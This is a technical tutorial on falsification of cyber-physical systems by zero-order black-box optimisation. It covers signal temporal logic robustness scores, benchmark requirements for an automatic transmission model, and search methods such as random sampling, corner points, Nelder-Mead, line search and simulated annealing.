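# Finding failures in autonomous systems with zero-order black-box optimisation

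## What falsification is and what a search can do without a model

Falsification tests an engineered system by searching for a case in which the system breaks a stated requirement. Engineers use it mainly on cyber-physical systems, such as robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers, in which software and physical machinery act on each other over time. The tester writes down what the system must do or avoid, runs the system in simulation under many conditions, and looks for a single run that violates the requirement. Such a run, together with the conditions that produced it, is called a counterexample.

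Often the tester can only run the system and observe it. The tester has no equations for the system, its code is closed or too large to analyse, and nobody can calculate how a small change in the conditions would change the outcome. The tester can still score each run by how close the system came to failing, and use the scores so far to choose the next test. Zero-order black-box optimisation is the branch of mathematics that deals with how to make these choices.

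### The parts of the problem

A common scenario in research is a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a Stanford thesis, uses a crosswalk to test a rule-based driving policy. The system under test is the driving software together with the simulator, which supplies the road, the car's physics and the pedestrian. The requirement might be that the car never comes within one metre of the pedestrian. The input is whatever the tester can set, such as where the pedestrian starts, how fast she walks, when she steps out, and how noisy the car's sensors are. Many papers call these settings disturbances. A counterexample would be one combination of these settings, such as a fast walker who appears late from behind a parked van, along with the run in which the car passes 60 centimetres from her.

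Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, put this into a compact form. An input *x* is a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step. The simulation *f* turns it into a sequence of states, *s* = *f*(*x*), and *ψ* stands for the state sequences that satisfy the requirement. Falsification is then the task of finding

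*x* such that *f*(*x*) ∉ *ψ*.

The function *f* covers the car and the pedestrian together, because a collision requirement involves both and testing the driving software alone could not check it.

A finite simulation cannot falsify every requirement. "The car never hits anyone" is a safety property, meaning that it rules out a bad event, so a run that contains the event refutes it. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, and no finite run can refute it, since the car might still arrive after the simulation ends. Adding a deadline makes the requirement falsifiable. One of the survey's examples requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds, so a 100-second run is enough to show a violation.

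A counterexample also does not show how often the failure would occur. A collision with a pedestrian who sprints into the road at the worst possible instant counts as much as a collision with one who strolls. Corso and colleagues therefore separate falsification from two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure, which both need a model of how probable each disturbance is.

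### One failure against many passes

Formal verification starts from the same requirement and tries to prove that no permitted input can violate it. A single counterexample shows that the system violates the requirement, however many tests it passed beforehand. Passing tests doesn't prove that the system meets the requirement. A car that completes ten thousand simulated crossings without a near miss may still fail at a walking speed between two of those tested. How much confidence the tests justify depends on statistics and on assumptions about the system, and the Stanford AI Lab, in an introduction to the subject, lists this among the questions that need more research. If a verification tool stops without finding a proof, it is also still unknown whether the system meets the requirement.

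Proof is the better result where it is available, but it is not always available. Hybrid automata are a standard mathematical model of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches such as gear changes, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether one ever enters a set of bad states. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) cite this result in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* and give the example of a small automatic transmission model, with 69 blocks and two continuous state variables, vehicle speed and engine speed. Over 30 seconds, either the vehicle must stay under 120 km/h or the engine must stay under 4,500 revolutions per minute. The formal tools of the time could not handle the model because of its lookup tables and switching conditions, but simulation produces a throttle signal that pushes both speeds over their limits.

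Falsification can still be useful after a system has been proved to meet its requirement. Abbas and colleagues point out that the same search can find runs that barely satisfy the requirement, which a yes-or-no proof would not reveal and which a designer may well want to see.

### What "model-free" leaves in place

The search is model-free only in the sense that it uses no equations, code or gradients of the system under test. It still relies on the simulator, which is itself a model of how tyres grip, how sensors err and how pedestrians walk. Every counterexample is therefore in the first place a fact about how the software behaves in that simulator. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the search can miss failures that would happen on a wet road. If they grip worse, it can find failures that no real car would show, so a tester has good reason to replay a counterexample on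 a more faithful simulator or on hardware before calling it a fault. White-box guarantees have a similar weakness. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, note that even correct-by-construction controllers are guaranteed correct only relative to an assumed, and often simplified, model.

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, a white box if someone can describe it analytically or in a formal modelling language, and a grey box if it lies in between. The label depends partly on whether the tester can use what they know about the system. For example, a tester may be able to inspect all of a neural network's weights but, with millions or billions of them, have no practical way to use this knowledge, and so treat the network as a black box.

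Grey-box work takes several forms. In *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software*, Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues only simulate the physical plant but analyse the controller's code symbolically, with symbols in place of particular numbers. In *Application of black-box optimization on system verification*, Leung (2020) runs the system without looking inside it and adds one piece of outside knowledge, which is how smoothly the result varies with the starting conditions.

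### What one query returns

The search needs a numerical score to compare runs. For the crosswalk, an obvious choice is the smallest distance between car and pedestrian during the run, minus the required one metre. A run with a closest approach of 3.2 metres scores 2.2, and the run with a closest approach of 60 centimetres scores −0.4. A negative score means that the car violated the requirement. A general method computes this kind of score, called robustness, for requirements written in a temporal logic, which is a formal language for statements about signals over time.

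Optimisation theory classifies methods by what they learn each time they query the function they are minimising. The source of the answers goes by the name of an oracle, and the usual orders are these:

- A zero-order oracle takes an input and returns the value of the function there, which in falsification means one simulation and one score.
- A first-order oracle returns the gradient, the list of slopes that tells how the score would change if each component of the input moved a little. Some authors, among them Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, count the value as part of the answer.
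- A second-order oracle returns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes themselves change. In *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) the product of that matrix with a chosen vector also qualifies.

For an input of *d* numbers, a zero-order query returns one number, while a gradient contains *d*. A method can approximate the gradient from scores alone by changing each component slightly in turn and measuring how the score changes. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg, 2026) reviews many such constructions, the simplest of which needs *d* + 1 simulations per gradient. The method is still zero-order because it never receives a derivative from the system.

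In optimisation theory, "black box" means that the algorithm learns about the function only through queries, whose answers may include derivatives, so Chewi counts gradient descent as a black-box method. *Convex Optimization* (2014) follows the same usage and reserves the term "derivative-free optimisation" for the case in which only values are available. In work on falsification, "black box" usually means that narrower case, as Leung states explicitly. Even so, a black-box search need not be zero-order, because a simulation produces a whole record of speeds and positions before that record is reduced to a score. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives a language model the output signals and their names along with the score. That search treats the system as a black box because it uses none of the system's equations, but it draws on more than zero-order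 information.

### The search loop

Nearly all the methods share one loop, which in the crosswalk case runs as follows.

1. The search proposes an input: a starting point, a walking speed, a moment to step out, a level of sensor noise.
2. The simulator runs the car through the scene and returns the trajectory.
3. A separate program compares the trajectory with the requirement and returns the score.
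4. If the score is negative, the search stops and reports the counterexample. Otherwise it records the result and uses it to pick the next input.
5. When the simulation budget runs out, the search stops without a counterexample and can report the run with the lowest score.

*S-TaLiRo*, by Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, describes a tool with this structure and demonstrates it on a heating problem. Ten rooms share four heaters, no room may fall below its own minimum temperature, and the system has 3,360 discrete configurations. The search could choose the ten starting temperatures, each between 17 and 18 degrees, and an input signal that varied over time between 1 and 2. Because a computer cannot search over arbitrary curves, the signal was a smooth curve through four control points. The tool searched over the resulting fourteen numbers and found a combination with a score of −0.429.

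For the loop to work, the system's input must be expressible as a finite list of numbers within known bounds. In the framework of Abbas and colleagues, the same input must also always give the same output, which lets an engineer replay a counterexample. If a simulator draws random numbers, the tester can fix the random seed or make it part of the input.

Methods differ mostly in step 4, the rule that turns the history of inputs and scores into the next input. Uniform random sampling ignores the history, which is adequate when failures are common. If one input in 100,000 leads to a violation, it needs 100,000 simulations on average to find one. Rules that use the history assume that the scores so far give some indication of where to search next.

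No rule can make that bet safe for all systems. Chewi states a classical theorem about functions on a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, whose value changes by at most *L* times the largest change in any coordinate. To come within *ε* of the minimum of every such function, where *ε* is less than *L*/2, a deterministic zero-order algorithm needs at least ⌊*L*/(2*ε*)⌋^*d* queries. With fourteen inputs, as in the heating problem, and *ε* = *L*/10, that is 5^14, or about 6.1 billion simulations, which would take about 190 years at one per second. The theorem concerns the worst function in the class. A real system can be far easier, particularly because falsification can stop at any negative score instead of finding the minimum.

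Variants of the theorem hold for algorithms that receive gradients and for randomised ones, which is relevant to the common claim that zero-order search avoids local minima. A local minimum is an input whose score is no worse than that of any nearby input, though better inputs may exist elsewhere. The terms "black box" and "zero-order" describe only what information the search receives, so such a search may keep exploring distant regions or get stuck in the first local minimum it finds.

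### Why testers end up here

Learned controllers are a large part of the reason for testing autonomous systems as black boxes. Engineers used to design controllers by hand from the physics of the machine, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from demonstrations or trial and error. Elimelech and colleagues observe that such training generally gives no guarantee about rare situations. White-box analysis has made progress on networks with a known, convenient architecture or with few inputs, but the Stanford AI Lab judged that it did not scale to the large networks in practical use. Checking the network alone would not be enough anyway, because the requirement concerns the car on the road, where the network's outputs affect its later inputs.

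That feedback also limits what a tester can choose. The images a camera-driven car receives, for example, depend on where the car has driven so far, so the tester cannot choose them freely. Elimelech and colleagues therefore treat the environment as the input and let the simulator generate the images during the run. Such rich simulators are slow, so researchers judge a falsification method chiefly by how much simulation it needs to find a failure. The systems under test also tend to be mature, with the easy faults already removed. Some developers do not want to reveal how their product works, and an outside examiner can then do little more than run it.

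### Origins

The field took its present shape around 2010. *Falsification of LTL Safety Properties in Hybrid Systems* (Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi, 2009) combined robot motion planning with model checking to find violations of temporal-logic requirements. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* (Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2010) treated the task as optimisation, using a random walk over inputs that favours runs with lower robustness. Donzé's Matlab toolbox Breach also appeared in 2010. S-TaLiRo followed in 2011, with Monte Carlo and ant-colony searches for models in Simulink, a simulation environment that many developers of control software use. According to Annapureddy and colleagues, Breach was then the only other public toolbox that computed robustness for real-valued signals, and it could not yet falsify requirements on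 arbitrary Simulink models. Verimag, the laboratory that hosts the Breach website, now lists falsification with a choice of optimisers among the toolbox's main uses.

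## Turning a requirement into a score to minimise

The crosswalk score was easy to write because the requirement compares one distance with one limit. Other requirements involve several signals and deadlines, for example that a gearbox that shifts into first gear must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express these requirements, including their time limits. Fixed rules assign a score to every STL formula, so once the tester has written the requirement in STL, a program can score any run.

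### The rules of robustness

The simplest STL formulas are predicates, which compare a quantity with a limit at one moment, such as "the speed is at most 120". Longer formulas build on predicates with "not", "and" and operators that refer to a window of time. "Always" requires a formula to hold at every moment in the window, and "eventually" requires it to hold at at least one moment. "Until" requires one formula to hold up to the moment another becomes true.

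The score of a run is its robustness, ρ, which gives the margin by which the run satisfies the requirement. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards, starting with the predicates. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* sets out the standard rules, which for a run *s* at time *t* are these:

| Formula | What it requires at time *t* | Robustness at time *t* |
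|---|---|---|
| predicate *h*(*s*(*t*)) ≥ 0 | the quantity *h* is not negative | *h*(*s*(*t*)) |
| not φ | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ, *s*, *t*) |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | both formulas hold | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, *s*, *t*) and ρ(φ₂, *s*, *t*) |
| always[*a*, *b*] φ | φ holds at every moment from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* | the smallest ρ(φ, *s*, *t*′) in that window |
| eventually[*a*, *b*] φ | φ holds at some moment from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* | the largest ρ(φ, *s*, *t*′) in that window |

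The rules for "or" and "if … then" follow from these. "φ₁ or φ₂" means the same as "not (not φ₁ and not φ₂)", so its robustness is −min(−ρ(φ₁), −ρ(φ₂)), which is the larger of ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂). "If φ₁ then φ₂" means "not φ₁, or φ₂", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ₁) and ρ(φ₂).

As with the crosswalk score, a negative value means a violation and a positive one means that the run satisfies the requirement. Zero settles nothing. "At most 120" and "below 120" have the same robustness, and a run that peaks at exactly 120 satisfies one and violates the other. The search therefore accepts only a value below zero. With *f* for the simulator and *x* for the input, as before, falsification becomes the following problem:

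minimise ρ(φ, *f*(*x*), 0) over all permitted inputs *x*, and stop at the first *x* for which it is negative.

### From a signal to a list of numbers

As in the heating problem, the search chooses an input signal's values only at a few control points, and a fixed interpolation rule fills in the rest. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, Fan and Menghi, 2022) specifies a permitted range, a number of control points and an interpolation rule for each input signal. The rule can hold each value constant until the next control point, join the values with straight lines, or draw a smooth cubic curve through them. Pchip, a common cubic rule, never overshoots the control points, so the signal stays within its permitted range.

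The optimiser's list has one number for each control point, counted across all the signals. Formica and colleagues used 10 numbers for a car transmission with a throttle and a brake, 20 for a steam condenser, and 126 for a wind turbine whose input is the wind speed over 630 seconds. Their F-16 model has no time-varying input, so its list holds only the aircraft's three starting angles.

This choice excludes from the search every signal that the interpolation cannot produce. Seven evenly spaced throttle points over 50 seconds are 8.3 seconds apart, so no input in the search space contains a one-second press of the throttle. Three brake points are 25 seconds apart, so no input contains a brief tap of the brake either. If the system fails only on excluded inputs, the search will miss the failure however long it runs.

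More control points allow more signals, but they also lengthen the list, and the worst-case number of simulations grows exponentially with the list's length. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) starts with coarse signals, based on the observation that these either solve typical falsification problems immediately or need only small changes to do so. This observation is about the problems researchers usually test, which a new system may not resemble.

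Other tools make a different compromise. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly competition between falsification tools. One entrant, FalCAuN, places a control point every two seconds on the transmission model but allows only three throttle values (0, 50 and 100) and two brake values (0 and 325). This format can represent quick changes that seven smooth points cannot, but it excludes all the values in between. The competition also has a division with a fixed input format, in which the throttle and brake may jump at most once every five seconds. A requirement can be easy to falsify in one format and hard in another because the formats allow different inputs.

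### A worked example: AT1

AT1 is one of the competition's requirements. The system under test is a Simulink model of a car with a four-speed automatic transmission, which starts at rest. Its inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. Its outputs are the car's speed, the engine speed and the selected gear. AT1 requires the car to stay at or below 120 miles per hour for the first 20 seconds:

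always[0, 20] (speed ≤ 120).

At any moment the predicate has a robustness of 120 minus the speed. "Always" takes the smallest of these values over the 20 seconds, which belongs to the moment of highest speed, so

ρ = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds).

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* works through two inputs to this model. Each input is a list of ten numbers, seven for throttle points and three for brake points, evenly spaced over 50 seconds with pchip interpolation. The brake is zero in both.

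- With full throttle at the first three points and none at the other four, the car reaches 119.6 at the 20-second mark. The score is about +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but by then the window has closed.
- With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark. The score is about −0.21, and the input is a counterexample.

The two throttle signals are identical until the third control point, at 16.7 seconds. After that, the throttle in the near miss is interpolated towards zero at 25 seconds, and it has dropped to about 65 by 20 seconds. Easing off for those last 3.3 seconds makes the car roughly 0.6 miles per hour slower, enough to keep it under the limit.

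Full throttle without braking is presumably the fastest start this car can make, and it exceeds the limit by only a fifth of a mile per hour, so the counterexamples must lie in a small corner of the ten-dimensional search space, where the early throttle is near its maximum and the brake is near zero. In the competition, uniform random sampling found none of them in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. Formica and colleagues also found none in 50 runs of up to 300 simulations, even though they guided the search with a sensible score. They minimised the robustness of AT1 using simulated annealing, a random walk that favours lower scores.

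The last two throttle points in the example, at 41.7 and 50 seconds, have no effect on the score because they change the signal only after the 20-second window has closed. The search still has to choose values for them, and it cannot detect from any change in the score that they are irrelevant.

### Where the score misleads

The robustness rules always give the score the correct sign, but the search also needs the score to fall as inputs get closer to a violation. Often it doesn't, because of the minimum and maximum operations in the rules and because of the signals themselves.

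The minimum and maximum operations put kinks in the score. The steam condenser in the benchmark must keep its pressure between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. At any moment the robustness is the smaller of two margins, pressure minus 87 and 87.5 minus pressure. It peaks at 0.25 when the pressure is 87.25, where the slope jumps from +1 to −1, so no gradient exists there. "Always" takes a minimum over time, so it can also create a kink when a small change in the input moves the worst moment from one part of the run to another. Methods that assume a smooth score can go wrong near these kinks.

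Taking a minimum or maximum also discards almost everything that happened in the run. Two drives with the same top speed in the first 20 seconds get the same AT1 score, even if one car held that speed for ten seconds and the other reached it only for an instant.

#### Plateaus

A plateau is a region where the score does not change. The requirements AT51 to AT54 produce plateaus because they concern the selected gear. AT51 requires that whenever the gearbox shifts into first gear during the first 30 seconds, it stays there for 2.5 seconds. AT52 to AT54 require the same for second, third and fourth gear. The gear signal takes only the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the margins computed from it take only a few values. A run that holds first gear for 2.6 seconds can get the same score as one that holds it for ten, although the first run came within a tenth of a second of a violation. *Large Language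 Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5.

In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Ernst and Fejlek (2024) tried CMA-ES, a search method that samples a cloud of inputs and shifts it towards the lowest scores, on a requirement for a car. The requirement forbids any run in which the car exceeds 50 in the first ten seconds, is in first gear at some point in the next ten and is in fourth gear at some point in the ten after that. CMA-ES almost always stopped at once, because all the neighbouring inputs it tried had the same score.

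Plateaus matter less when failures are common. All four gear requirements have plateaus, but uniform random sampling falsifies AT52 after only about four simulations on average, so the search hardly needs guidance there. AT51 and AT54 are harder to falsify. When Formica and colleagues used robustness alone, only 4% of their runs found a counterexample to either requirement.

#### Signals on different scales

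The rules compare margins as numbers, whatever their units, so one margin can hide another. Researchers call this the scale problem. It can arise with engine speed and road speed, for example, because engine speed runs into thousands of revolutions per minute while road speed stays in the tens or low hundreds.

Requirement AT6a shows how it arises. If the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 miles per hour for the first four. By the rule for "if … then", the robustness is the larger of these two numbers:

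- the peak engine speed minus 3,000
- 35 minus the peak road speed in the first four seconds.

The number for road speed can never exceed 35, so if the engine peaks at 4,200, the score is 1,200 however fast the car goes. Road speed has no influence on the score until the engine's peak drops below 3,035.

The masking did little harm in this case. Using robustness alone, Formica and colleagues falsified AT6a in all 50 of their runs over the standard input range. A violation requires low engine speed, so reducing engine speed first probably helps the search.

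A difference in scale between margins can also make a search fail completely. Ernst and Fejlek started CMA-ES from 50 random inputs on a requirement about engine speed alone, and 12 of the runs found a counterexample after 2,500 simulations. When they added a road-speed condition with "and", none of the 50 runs succeeded, even though the earlier counterexamples still violated the longer requirement. The score for "and" is the smaller of the two margins, and the road-speed margin is usually far smaller than the engine-speed margin, which is measured in revolutions per minute. The search was therefore mostly minimising the road-speed margin.

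### Changing the score

One remedy is to change how the rules combine margins, since that is the source of the problem. A set of rules for scoring formulas is called a semantics. Several semantics replace the minimum and maximum, some with averages or smooth functions, which suit gradient-based optimisation.

*Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example* (Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) compares the standard rules with one that averages over time. In the simulated example, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car for 30 seconds. The search chooses one number for how hard the car ahead accelerates and another for how hard it brakes. The requirement is that the gap between the cars always exceeds a minimum safe distance. If a run satisfies the requirement, the averaging rule, MARV (mean alternative robustness value), returns the average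 margin over the run instead of the smallest one.

The researchers chose 20 values for each of the two inputs and simulated all 400 combinations. The two semantics agreed on the sign every time. They differed where the car ahead accelerates hard and brakes little. The gap then only grows, so the standard score, which is the smallest margin, is set at time zero, before the inputs have had any effect, and is the same across the region. The average margin varies there because it depends on how quickly the gap opens, so it gives the search a direction to follow.

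The study did not test whether a search finds counterexamples faster with MARV, and it had only two inputs. Averaging can also hide a near miss. A run with a margin of 100 metres for 29 seconds and 1 metre for one second averages 96.7, while a run with a steady margin of 20 metres averages 20. A search using MARV would move towards the steady run, although the other came much closer to a violation. Ramezani and colleagues suggest using several semantics in the same search. In their experience with industrial systems, simulation takes most of the time, so computing extra scores for a run adds little.

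The same study shows that a tester can also change the requirement. Ramezani and colleagues required a gap large enough for the rear car to avoid a crash if the car ahead brakes, rather than just a gap above zero, which would mean only that the cars do not collide. They report that this stricter requirement made falsification significantly easier. In one violating run, the gap became too small at about 14 seconds and the cars collided at about 22 seconds. However, some violations do not end in a collision and show only that a crash could follow if the car ahead braked, so the tester has to check each counterexample for an actual collision.

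#### QB-robustness

Khandait and colleagues describe ForeSee, a tool designed to address the scale problem. It uses QB-robustness, which combines quantitative margins with true-or-false (Boolean) evaluation. The tool computes a margin for one selected part of the formula and checks only whether the other parts hold, so it never compares two margins in different units.

When φ₁ is selected in "φ₁ and φ₂", the score is the robustness of φ₁ as long as φ₂ holds. If φ₂ fails, the run is already a counterexample. Selecting the engine-speed part of Ernst and Fejlek's longer requirement removes the misleading road-speed margin and restores the earlier score, which had succeeded in 12 of 50 runs.

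For "φ₁ or φ₂" with φ₁ selected, the score is the robustness of φ₁ if φ₂ fails. If φ₂ holds, the whole formula holds regardless of φ₁, and the score is plus infinity. The selection therefore matters. In AT6a, if the road-speed part is selected, every run in which the engine reaches 3,000 scores infinity, which creates a new plateau. If the engine part is selected, every run in which the car exceeds 35 within the time limit is scored by how far the engine went over 3,000, which the search can try to reduce.

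Nobody can be sure in advance which part of the requirement will guide the search best, so ForeSee also searches over the parts, returning more often to those where the score has been falling. Every trial uses simulations, which are wasted if no single part guides the search well.

#### Scores written by hand

An engineer who knows the system can often say what kind of input is likely to cause trouble. Formica and colleagues built a tool, ATheNA, that adds such knowledge to the score:

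*f* = *p* · *f*ₐ + (1 − *p*) · *f*ₘ.

Here *f*ₐ is the robustness, *f*ₘ is a function that the engineer writes by hand, and *p* is a weight between 0 and 1. For AT1, *f*ₘ could be the average brake value minus the average throttle value, which is lowest when the driver accelerates hard and never brakes. In the paper's example both functions lie between −1 and 1, so neither dominates the other. The search stops only when the robustness is negative, so a badly chosen *f*ₘ can waste simulations but cannot produce a false counterexample.

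Formica and colleagues tested seven weights on 39 combinations of requirement and input range, with 50 runs for each weight and at most 300 simulations per run. The share of runs that found a counterexample changed sharply with the weight on some requirements, here over the standard input range:

| Requirement | Robustness only | Equal weights | Hand-written function only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT51 (first gear) | 4% | 12% | 36% |
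| AT54 (fourth gear) | 4% | 50% | 62% |
| AT6a (engine and road speed) | 100% | 96% | 40% |

On the gear requirements, robustness forms plateaus that give the search no direction, and the hand-written functions supplied one. On AT6a, robustness already worked, and the hand-written function led the search away from the failures. A mixture of the two gave the best result on 18 of the 34 combinations where the weight made a difference. For one requirement, on the gap between two cars in a chain of five, only a mixture found counterexamples, and it did so in at most 6% of runs. On three combinations, no weight produced a counterexample.

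The best weight varied between requirements, and a tester would not know it in advance for a new system. In the 2026 competition, ATheNA's developers gave robustness a weight of zero for both AT51 and AT54. In the division with free input formats, the tool falsified AT51 in five of ten runs and AT54 in none, so it did not repeat its earlier success on AT54.

Writing the functions also requires knowledge that a strict black-box tester lacks. One author spent about five hours on each model, reading publications about it, looking at its blocks and running it on about ten inputs. Less preparation may be enough, since two undergraduates who saw only a short description of each model wrote functions in about six minutes on average. For five of six requirements, at least one student's function led to a counterexample in a single run of up to 1,500 simulations. The search remains zero-order because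 the optimiser still receives only one number per simulation, but that number partly depends on a person's understanding of the system.

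## Direct search, simulated annealing and population methods

Once a program can score every run, the search needs a rule for choosing the next input. The oldest rules use the scores directly, without fitting a model of how the score depends on the input. Some repeatedly adjust a single input. Others keep a few inputs, or a probability distribution from which they draw the next batch.

A toy problem is enough to follow the arithmetic. An input consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 10, and its score is

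*f* = |*x*₁ − 8| + |*x*₂ − 3| − 1.

The falsifying set is a diamond around (8, 3) that covers 2% of the square. In a real problem this formula would be unknown, and each value of *f* would require a simulation.

### Random sampling and corner points

Uniform random sampling draws every number independently from its permitted range, simulates the result and stops at the first negative score. It stores nothing between simulations. If the falsifying set occupies a fraction *p* of the search space, *N* simulations find a counterexample with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the average number of simulations needed is 1/*p*, which is 50 for the toy problem. Plateaus and mismatched units do not affect the method, because it uses only the sign of the score. All the simulations can run in parallel.

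Random sampling is the baseline for cleverer methods, and on the standard benchmark it is often hard to beat by much. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* reprints its results on 21 requirements, with ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each. Random sampling found a violation in every run for 12 requirements, with averages from 4 to 251 simulations. It found violations in only some runs for three requirements, and in none for the other six, including AT1. Since none of the 15,000 simulations for AT1 produced a violation, probably fewer than about one input in 5,000 violates it.

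Engineers have long known that systems tend to fail when every input value is at its limit, but random sampling almost never tests such inputs. In these inputs, called corner points, each of the *n* numbers is at its lower or upper bound, so there are 2^*n* corners. Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method*, combine corner points with random sampling in a method called Hybrid Corner-Random. Starting with a corner, it alternates between untried corners and random points until it runs out of corners, then continues with random points. Since every second simulation is random, it needs at most about twice as many simulations as random sampling alone, and it can need far fewer.

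AT1 shows how large the gain can be. The format with seven throttle points and three brake points has 1,024 corners, and the corner with full throttle and no brake throughout is a counterexample. Any corner with full throttle at the first four points and no brake at the first two produces the same signals up to 25 seconds, so at least 16 corners are counterexamples. Testing corners in random order would find one after about 60 simulations on average.

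Testing the corners of the input space can also help where following the score does not lead to a failure. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) describes a small switched system with two inputs between −1 and 1 that fails at and near the corner (1, 1). Over roughly nine-tenths of the input square, the slope of the score does not lead to that corner, so a search that follows the score will tend to miss the failure. Testing all four corners finds it in at most four tests.

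The approach becomes impractical when the list of numbers is long, since a list of 20 already has more than a million corners. It also misses failures that occur only at intermediate values. For example, violating a requirement for a particular sequence of gears may take a moderate throttle at a particular moment.

### Nelder-Mead

Nelder-Mead, published in 1965, is a purely local method. It stores *n* + 1 inputs and their scores, which for two numbers form a triangle, and in each iteration tries to replace the worst of them:

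1. Sort the points by score and find the centre *c* of all of them except the worst, *w*.
2. Reflect the worst point through that centre, to *r* = *c* + (*c* − *w*), and simulate *r*.
3. If *r* is the best point so far, try going twice as far in the same direction and keep the better of the two.
4. If *r* is better than the second-worst point but not the best, keep it.
5. Otherwise try a point closer to the centre. If that fails too, pull all the points halfway towards the best one and simulate them again.

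In the toy problem, the triangle (4, 5), (6, 4), (5, 1) has scores 5, 2 and 4. The worst point is (4, 5) and the centre of the other two is (5.5, 2.5), so the reflection is (7, 0). This scores 3, and the method keeps it. Now (5, 1) is the worst point. Its reflection, (8, 3), scores −1, so the method has found a counterexample after five simulations.

The toy problem has only one dip. Suppose it had a second, whose lowest point at (2, 8) scored 0.5. A small triangle that started there would normally close in on (2, 8) and stay, because no step of the method tests a distant region. A plateau, where all the scores are equal, is worse. No new point counts as an improvement, so the triangle shrinks repeatedly without yielding any information about where lower scores might be.

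Testers therefore usually combine Nelder-Mead with some global exploration. Ramezani and colleagues first tried 100 random points, then started Nelder-Mead from the best of them. Globalised Nelder-Mead, which Corso and colleagues list among the optimisers in falsification software, restarts the local search from new points.

### Line-search falsification

Line-search falsification, developed by the same Chalmers University of Technology researchers as Hybrid Corner-Random, uses the score as well as corners and randomness. It draws a random line across the search space, searches along it for a while and then draws another. It needs only three points at a time, whatever the number of inputs.

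On the toy problem, the search starts in the middle of the square at (5, 5), which scores 4. Suppose it draws a direction that falls by half a unit for every unit it moves right. The line meets the edges of the square at (0, 7.5) and (10, 2.5), which score 11.5 and 1.5. The right-hand end is the best of the three points, so the search discards the left half of the line and tests the middle of the right half, (7.5, 3.75), which scores 0.25. That point is now the best, so the search tests the middle of the stretch on each side of it. It first tests (6.25, 4.375), which scores 2.125, and then (8.75, 3.125), which scores −0.125 and is a counterexample, found on the sixth simulation.

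In the experiments, the search stopped testing a line after three consecutive tests without improvement. If it had found nothing better than the line's starting point, the next line started from the second-best point on the old one, which the researchers found helped the search avoid getting stuck. They compared four ways of choosing a line's ends. The best was to extend the line in both directions until it reached the boundary, sometimes bending it along the boundary as far as a corner. Lines that start at the current point and run only one way can be very short.

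Ramezani and colleagues tested the methods on the 2019 competition benchmark and several other published problems, with 20 runs per requirement and up to 1,000 simulations per run. They used a variant of robustness in which both margins of an "and" affect the score. The results divide sharply by difficulty:

- Where corners or random points were enough, Hybrid Corner-Random needed the fewest simulations, and the optimisers mostly wasted effort. It falsified one requirement on the chain of five cars with its very first simulation.
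- On three transmission requirements that corners and random points never falsified, line search succeeded in all 20 runs and Nelder-Mead in none.
- On one hard requirement for the chain of cars, with a fixed input format, line search succeeded in 10% of runs. Nelder-Mead and SNOBFIT, which fits simple models around the points it has tested, never succeeded.
- On two other transmission requirements Nelder-Mead was the best of the three.
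- None of the methods falsified the requirement on the steam condenser.

Over the whole set, line search falsified the most problems, and Hybrid Corner-Random, which ignores the size of the score, did better than Nelder-Mead, which depends on it. Some of that success is due to the benchmark, because many of its requirements fail at extreme inputs. Testing corners should be less effective on systems that fail in the middle of their input range.

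### Simulated annealing

Nelder-Mead gets stuck because it refuses to move to a worse point. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts one. It stores the current input *x*, its score and a number *T* called the temperature, along with the best input so far. Each iteration proposes a new input *x*′, simulates it and computes the change in score, Δ = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*). If Δ is zero or negative, the search moves to *x*′. If Δ is positive, it moves there with probability

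exp(−Δ/*T*).

The search then lowers the temperature a little, often by multiplying it by a constant just under 1, and repeats. Corso and colleagues write the same rule with β in place of 1/*T*.

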